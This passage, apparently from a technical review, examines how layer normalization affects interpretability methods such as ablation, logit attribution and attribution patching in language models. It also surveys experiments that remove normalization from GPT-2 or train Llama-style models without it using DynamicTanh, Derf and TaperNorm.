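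Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that normalization produces part of this compensation. Suppose an ablation affects only the final residual stream. Let $S$ be the original scale factor and $S'$ the new one. If $z$ is the logit of the correct token and $\Delta$ is the change that the ablation would cause with the scale factor frozen, then the actual change is

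$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta.$$

Suppose an attention head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10. If removing the head makes the scale factor about 2% smaller, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, normalization amplifies the remaining 9.5 to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by only 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Ablating a head usually lowers the scale factor because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. From a million tokens of text, they took the 2% where the head contributed most to the correct logit. The scale factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In this model, the last attention layer and the last feed-forward layer run in parallel, so no later layer could have compensated.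 Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct logit, although the head had been supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the scale factor makes up for about 30% of a head's contribution, averaged over many layers of several models. They also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and the model recovers 0.3 logits, 0.15 of which come from the scale factor, then the scale factor makes up for 30% of the head's contribution but provides half of the self-repair.

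The estimate is also rough. It covers only the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because extreme values otherwise dominated the average. An average of 30% could mean that the scale factor makes up for the head's whole contribution on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

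Two later studies tested whether rescaling could explain why other components become more important after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) used a task like the one with John and Mary. Three attention heads in GPT-2 Small help supply the right name, but removing them lowers that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads compensate by roughly tripling their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

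Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by how much each one's ablation effect grew after the first three were removed. This ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head 94.1% of the time, which rose to 98.3% when the scale factors were frozen. With the factors frozen, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling therefore made unrelated heads look more important, but it did not create the backups.

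Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models judge statements true or false. In each model, they changed one or two neurons that carry more than half of the verdict and measured how later components' contributions changed. A change in the final scale factor multiplies every direct contribution by the same positive number, so it cannot by itself make a neuron that opposed the correct answer support it. But one neuron's contribution in Qwen2.5-7B went from −5.7 to +8.7 logits, and the contributions of neurons in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also changed sign.

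Ahmad and colleagues then calculated the most that rescaling could have explained for these three neurons. In half the cases, rescaling would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction, and in the others it explained at most 4.5% of the change. They chose the neurons as clear examples of compensation, and their largest interventions went well beyond natural activations, so 4.5% is not an upper limit for self-repair in general.

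These results are consistent with the earlier estimate because Rushing and Nanda counted the boost to the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues counted only the change in one neuron's contribution. A 2% change in the scale factor hardly affects a single small contribution, but it can shift a logit of 10 by 0.2.

Rushing and Nanda regard the rescaling as a side effect of ablation, not something the model learned to do. An effect that runs through the scale factor is therefore weak evidence of a workaround unless it is much larger than the effect of comparable components. Components of similar length make the best comparison, because a component's length alone determines much of the change in the scale factor.

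### Methods that hold the scale factor fixed

Direct logit attribution credits each component with its share of a logit. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs $C_1, C_2, \dots$, so with the gain folded into a token's unembedding row $u$, the logit is

$$z = \sum_i \frac{u\cdot C_i}{S} + \text{constant}.$$

Each term is one component's share of the logit. The shares add up correctly because every component uses the same $S$, taken from the original run. They describe how the components produced this particular logit, but they don't predict what would happen if one were removed, since $S$ would then change. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, a component's share can differ considerably from the effect of removing it.

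*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the final rescaling as the mildest of three sources of error in direct logit attribution, after the effects of later attention and feed-forward layers, because rescaling changes the size of the scores but not their order within one prediction. This is true for components that write directly to the logits, but the scores miss the entire effect of a component that works only through the scale factor. For example, suppose the logit is the first coordinate of (3, −3, 40, −40) after normalization. Direct logit attribution gives the 40 and −40 no credit, although setting both to zero would make the logit about 13 times as large.

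Circuit tracing, which graphs how features inside a model affect one another and the output, also misses effects that work by changing the normalization scale factors. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the feed-forward layers with more interpretable features, then freeze the attention patterns and scale factors for one prompt. This makes the direct effects between features linear, so they add up. After a correction for the remaining errors, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

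Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms, so they also perturb features and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The graph has no arrows for influence through the scale factor, so a component that acts only through that factor would look irrelevant. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. It recomputes the mean, which is a linear step, but freezes the number that normalization divides by, so its graphs can't show a feature that works the way StyleGAN's droplets may have.

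Attribution patching accounts for changes in the scale factor, but only approximately. It is a shortcut for activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a different prompt and reruns the model, so every activation needs a separate run. Nanda's shortcut multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output, which gives estimates for all activations from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that the shortcut is about 30,000 times faster for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

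The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and normalization responds differently to large ones. For a vector $x$ with mean zero, the derivative of normalization is

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\left(I-\frac{xx^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

*Observable Propagation* (2023) derives a formula of this form. The fraction in front makes the gradient smaller for longer vectors, and the part in brackets removes any change parallel to $x$. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that, as a consequence, multiplying the gradient by the whole input gives a result that approaches zero as epsilon does. Attribution patching would therefore estimate that deleting the entire vector has almost no effect.

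In the example, the estimate is good for a small change and poor for a deletion:

| Change to the 40s | Estimated change in the first output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise them to 44 | −0.0105 | −0.0096 |
| Delete them | +0.105 | +1.308 |

Nanda found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, where the estimates were accurate for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream.

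One remedy is to treat the scale factor as a constant when computing the gradient. *AtP* (2024) finds that this makes the estimates more accurate if the new vector has the same length as the old one, and usually if the cosine of the angle between them is below one half. It mostly does harm if the two vectors are nearly the same.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) freeze the scale factor for a different reason, to better measure what each component itself contributes. When one component shrinks, normalization amplifies the others, and an ordinary gradient subtracts this compensation from the component's importance.

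Freezing the scale factor is reasonable when the question is what a component writes, but it assumes that the component doesn't work through normalization. In the example, a gradient computed with the scale factor frozen is zero for both changes to the 40s. Nanda considers freezing sound only if the model doesn't use normalization to compute, and says it is an open question whether models do. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a forum post, reports that researchers analysing how a model completes the documentation of computer code seriously considered whether layer normalization was part of its algorithm.

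### Retraining a network that should not need the workaround

Interventions on a trained network show what a component does, but not why training produced it. To test whether it arose as a workaround, researchers can train matched networks that don't need one and see whether the component still appears. They can train these networks without normalization, or keep normalization and pass the lost value to the next layer directly, for example by adding the logarithm of the vector's norm as an extra input.

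The explicit route usually gives a cleaner comparison than removing normalization, which also changes the gradients and the learning rates at which a network can train stably. Either change could affect whether large components develop. Learning rates may explain why the experiments with DynamicTanh gave conflicting results.

An extra input could also change training just by adding weights. A suitable control would give the network the same input but fill it with the norm of a randomly chosen token. If the component shrinks only when the input carries the correct norm, the network probably developed it because that information was missing. Because chance influences which coordinates become large, researchers should repeat the training with several random seeds and look for large components in any direction, not just in the coordinate where they first found one.

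Separately trained networks can solve the same task differently, so the result would still not show what the component does in the original network, just as it did not for StyleGAN's droplets. Researchers therefore also need the frozen and recomputed runs on the original network.

Fine-tuning an existing network takes less compute than training a new one, but it is a weaker test of whether the component disappears, because a component that persists may be left over from earlier training. The distinctive weights of GPT-2's entropy neurons seem to have been left over in this way.

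## What happens when normalization is removed?

Language models can work without normalization. Researchers have removed it from trained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and have trained models with up to 70 billion parameters that never had it. In most of these cases the predictions were only slightly worse, although some smaller models trained from scratch did much worse.

### Removing it from a trained model

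Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, developed the method on GPT-2 Small. Only the scale factor has to go, because the rest of layer normalization is already linear. Heimersheim replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$, which the model recomputes for every token, with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over 16 sample texts:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot g+b.$$

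Removing normalization here means dividing every token's vector by the same constant, whereas freezing the scale factor in an experiment keeps each token's original value. If two tokens' vectors have standard deviations of 2 and 4 and the constant is 3, the resulting vectors have standard deviations of 0.67 and 1.33. The next layer now receives information about their original sizes directly.

Making this change everywhere at once ruined the model. Its loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. Heimersheim therefore removed the normalizations gradually and kept training the model on web text in between:

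1. Train for about 200 steps with every normalization in place.
2. Replace the normalizations in front of the feed-forward layers, one block at a time.
3. Do the same for the queries and keys in attention, and then for the values, which are more sensitive to the change.
4. Replace the final normalization.
5. Remove the exceptions. The first token and the end-of-text marker have much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so they start with a separate constant and switch to the common one at the end.

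A run took about 1,000 steps of half a million tokens each, or two hours on one GPU. The best model reached a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model trained the same way but with its normalizations kept. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that this gap is roughly the difference between a model with 117 million parameters and one with 93 million. In another run, which replaced all the normalizations inside the blocks at the same step, the loss on web text never fell below 3.1.

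### Results for every size of GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 models. The original procedure did not scale to the larger ones, so they added a penalty that pushes the standard deviations of different tokens towards a common value just before the final normalization. They also kept updating the average standard deviation during training until they fixed it. The table shows the losses on web text.

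| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned with normalization | Fine-tuned without it | Increase from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The models without normalization all score better than the originals, but only because they were fine-tuned on the same kind of text used in the test. The fair comparison is with the fine-tuned models that kept normalization, and these score slightly better than the models without it. Further fine-tuning did not eliminate this difference, so normalization seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

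The runs used between 150 million and 400 million tokens, at about half a million tokens per step. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed less than three times as much data. Larger models were harder to train, though. Baroni and colleagues had to search extensively for settings that worked, and some runs failed when the gradients suddenly became enormous, most often while the normalization for the values was being removed. They leave open what causes this instability and whether the method works on models larger than GPT-2 XL.

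Without normalization, GPT-2 XL also failed severely on a few sequences. These raised its average loss on The Pile to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, even though its median loss was only slightly higher. Since 99.9% of the token losses were below 49, the remaining 0.1% must have averaged more than 80,000. A loss that large requires two logits to differ by about 80,000, which a final normalization would ordinarily prevent. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, the average loss fell to 2.399, compared with 2.374 for the original. Normalization can therefore protect a model against unusual inputs while hardly affecting its average performance on familiar text.

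### What changed inside the models

In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector normally grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early block, making it nearly ten times as long as the vectors of other tokens. In the model without normalization, its length stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the penalty.

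Attention sinks declined much less. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Most attention sinks can therefore form without a very long first-token vector, which agrees with the experiments that suppressed massive activations by other means.

The first token's vector would probably have had to shrink once normalization was removed, whatever the reason for its length. With a constant divisor, the next layer would receive a first-token vector nearly ten times as long as the others, and its weights had not been trained on such an input. The shrinking therefore doesn't show that the vector's length served only to control normalization.

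Removing normalization also made direct logit attribution exact. In GPT-2 Small, the shares this method assigns to attention heads differed from the actual effects of removing the heads by an average of 49% of the effects' typical size. Fine-tuning alone raised this error to 58%, and removing normalization brought it to zero. It must be zero when the divisor is constant, because the two calculations are then the same. The 49% error is more informative because it measures how much of a typical head's effect on the logits depends on the change in the final scale factor.

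Removing normalization did not make attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, more accurate. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with the true effects on 480 prompts like the one about John and Mary, and the errors were about as large without normalization as with it. Normalization distorts these gradients in principle, but other nonlinear parts of the model, such as the softmax in attention, apparently limit the method's accuracy at least as much.

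### Training without normalization from the start

In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues plotted the inputs and outputs of layer normalization in trained image and speech models. The points for each token lie on a straight line, because normalization divides all the token's coordinates by the same number. Tokens with extreme values have larger standard deviations, so their lines are flatter. In the deeper layers, the lines together form an S-shaped curve that resembles tanh. The paper introduced DynamicTanh, which imitates this curve with $\tanh(\alpha x_i)$, where each layer learns a single $\alpha$.

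This function's output reflects a vector's size unless the vector is very large. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a gain of 1 and no bias, it turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into roughly (0.10, 0.20, 0.29, 0.38) and (10, 20, 30, 40) into (0.76, 0.96, 1.00, 1.00). Layer normalization would give both inputs the same output. The function turns (100, 200, 300, 400) into four values indistinguishable from 1, and doubling that vector doesn't change them. *SeeDNorm* (2025), which proposes a different normalization, describes DynamicTanh as preserving the input's norm but points out that its gradients vanish at extreme values.

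Tanh's flattening at the extremes is essential for training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced tanh with a plain multiplication by $\alpha$, an image classifier reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged, compared with 82.5% with tanh. GPT-2 can use a plain multiplication, but only after it has trained with normalization.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The loss with DynamicTanh was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the two smaller models and equal in the two larger ones. At every size, the DynamicTanh and RMSNorm models had the same average score on 15 benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model is the largest in any of these experiments.

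Replacing normalization with DynamicTanh in these models required other changes. Zhu and colleagues added a learned multiplier after the token embeddings and tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ in trial runs of 30 billion tokens. The best values were 0.8 in attention and 0.2 elsewhere for the smallest model, and 0.2 in attention and 0.05 elsewhere for the largest.

### Stronger replacements

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better curve than the one DynamicTanh uses. They found that a suitable function should be centred on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and either always rising or always falling. The best candidate was Derf, which uses the error function, another S-shaped curve, and adds a learned shift. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the validation loss was 2.94 with either layer normalization or Derf,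 and 2.97 with DynamicTanh.

Derf outperformed normalization on images, speech and DNA, but in all ten models, training loss was higher with either function than with normalization. Chen and colleagues conclude that these functions fit the training data less closely but generalize better, perhaps because a fixed curve cannot adapt to each input.

In *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead divided each vector by a measure of its size before applying tanh. Their Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a loss of 2.802, compared with 2.877 for RMSNorm and 2.894 for DynamicTanh. But this method still normalizes in the sense that it removes information about the vector's size. Multiplying the input to an attention layer by ten leaves the output unchanged, just as with RMSNorm.

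### Why did DynamicTanh do worse in later runs?

In later experiments, language models without normalization ranged from performing about as well as those with it to performing much worse. The losses in different rows are not comparable because the models trained on different text.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss with normalization | Loss with DynamicTanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 200 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 |
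| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.877 | 2.894 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 7.5 billion | 3.216 | 3.299 |
| Chen and colleagues | 124 million | not given | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* | 64 million | about 160 million | 3.631 | 4.313 |

Verma proposes that DynamicTanh restricts what a model can fit. The 64-million-parameter model was trained on 118 million tokens of text for slightly more than one pass. When Verma cut the text to 1 million tokens and trained for about 160 passes over it, the ordinary model nearly memorized the text. Its training loss fell to 0.12, but its loss on new text was 9.38. With DynamicTanh, the training loss was 2.47 and the loss on new text was 6.82. The restriction can therefore help when data is scarce and hurt when it is plentiful.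 The higher training losses that Chen and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation.

The ratio of data to parameters doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. Verma's model had 1.8 tokens of distinct text per parameter, and the largest Llama model had only about 3, yet the Llama model did as well with DynamicTanh as with normalization. The Llama run was more than 1,000 times as long in total, which suggests that DynamicTanh may mainly slow learning down. One of Verma's experiments partly supports this. In a model that combined DynamicTanh with a modified form of attention, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss from 4.25 to 3.38, level with an ordinary model. But the same attention with normalization reached 2.93, so the longer run did not close the whole gap.

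Tuning is another likely reason. Verma found that larger values of $\alpha$ steadily reduced the penalty at 118 million tokens, and Zhu and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each Llama model. Byun and colleagues chose each method's settings on their 1-billion-parameter model and reused them for the smaller one. Because the best starting value of $\alpha$ depends on model size, reusing the settings could have contributed to the larger gap at 374 million parameters.

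Zhu and colleagues also found that training at a higher learning rate requires a smaller starting $\alpha$ to stay stable, which fits the divergence that Qiu and colleagues saw at a learning rate of 0.0043. Verma's learning rate for the small model was only 0.0003, so a high learning rate cannot explain that model's penalty.

Architecture also affects stability. Two of Verma's six small Llama-style runs with DynamicTanh never started learning, while none of the GPT-2 runs failed this way. In follow-up runs, all three models trained successfully when Verma replaced SwiGLU in the feed-forward layers, but two of three still failed when Verma changed other Llama components instead. SwiGLU can produce very large values, which would push DynamicTanh into the flat part of its curve. But SwiGLU does not always cause failure, since the much larger Llama models trained successfully after tuning.

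### Fading normalization out during training

A model can also begin its training with normalization and lose it along the way. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, do this with TaperNorm, a weighted mixture of RMSNorm and multiplication by a constant:

$$\tau\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot g+(1-\tau)\,c\,x\odot\tilde g.$$

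The weight $\tau$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0. The constant $c$ makes the two parts match as closely as possible when $\tau$ begins to fall. $\tilde g$ is a second set of gains that starts as a copy of the first.

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the gains are 1. A vector with a root mean square of 2 comes out with a root mean square of 1 at every stage. A vector with a root mean square of 4 comes out at 1 at the start, 1.5 halfway through and 2 at the end. Differences in size therefore reach the next layer gradually, so the layer has time to adapt.

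Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. When they gradually removed every normalization except the final one, the loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5%. When they removed the final one too, and added a penalty to control the size of the last vector, the total increase was 0.8% to 1.8%. The multiplications that remain afterwards can be folded into the neighbouring weights, which made the 30-million-parameter model generate text 15% to 18% faster.

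They also applied the method to trained GPT-2 models of all four sizes. With every normalization removed, the models' losses on web text were within 0.03 of those Baroni and colleagues had obtained by removing normalizations one at a time. Training from scratch with TaperNorm has not been tested on models with more than 30 million parameters.

### Why the final normalization is harder to remove

The final normalization prevents a model from lowering its loss just by lengthening its last vector. Suppose there is no final normalization or bias, and we multiply the last vector by a number $s$. All the logits $z_i$ are then multiplied by $s$ too. If $y$ is the correct token and $p_i$ are the predicted probabilities, the loss changes at $s=1$ at a rate of

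$$\frac{d}{ds}\big(-\ln p_y\big)=\sum_i p_i z_i - z_y.$$

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logits. If the correct token has the highest logit, this average is lower than $z_y$, so the rate is negative and a longer vector reduces the loss. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the first token correct, the average is 3.70 and the rate is −0.30. Doubling the vector's length lowers the loss from 0.14 to 0.02. With a final normalization, $s$ has no effect on the logits, so the rate is zero.

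Kanavalau and colleagues found that the logits grew rapidly when they removed the final normalization without replacing it. They call this growth logit chasing, and they say that the final normalization anchors the scale of the last vector. The growth largely stopped when they added a penalty proportional to $(\mathrm{RMS}(x)-r)^2$, where $r$ is a fixed target. This penalty also brought the gradients inside the model back to about the size they had with a final normalization.

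The derivation applies only when the model already ranks the correct token first. If the third token had been correct in the example, the rate would have been +3.70, and lengthening the vector would have sharply increased the loss. Because text is partly unpredictable, such increases should at some point balance the decreases from correct predictions, so the formula doesn't imply that logits grow forever. A final normalization prevents the model from enlarging its logits by lengthening the vector, but training can still enlarge them by increasing the gains or the unembedding.

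Logit chasing might help explain why some of the GPT-2 models without normalization were overconfident. Baroni and colleagues used a penalty that pushes the vectors towards their current average length, which can drift upwards. The newer penalty has a fixed target, and with it GPT-2 XL without any normalization had an average loss of 2.65 on The Pile instead of 130. The two procedures also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

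### Did the original models still rely on workarounds?

Baroni and colleagues concluded in 2025 that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the 2026 version, they claim that these models do not need normalization at inference to perform comparably. The newer wording fits the evidence better. If a model does well without normalization, the operation is dispensable, but the original model may still have used it and may have arranged its activations to get around it.

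Fine-tuning changes the model, so the version without normalization may compute the same predictions in a different way, and Heimersheim acknowledges that findings about it may not transfer to the original. Heimersheim also suggests that researchers who freeze scale factors probably don't miss important behaviour, because a model adapts so easily to constant ones. But easy adaptation shows only that a short training run can produce a substitute. The unmodified GPT-2 fails completely with constant scale factors, but this is also weak evidence of a workaround, because the long first-token vectors alone could cause much of the damage.

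A small increase in average loss can also hide the removal of a mechanism that matters for only a few tokens. If a workaround lowered the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred, removing it would raise the average by 0.01, which is less than the increase from removing normalization at any size of GPT-2.

The penalties also complicate the comparison because they train a model to keep its final vectors at nearly the same length, which is much of what the final normalization did. The model can still express a quantity through the length of its last vector, but the penalties discourage this. A better comparison would leave the lengths free and check whether the model begins to store quantities in them and whether the components suspected of preserving those quantities shrink. None of these experiments tracked a particular quantity in this way.
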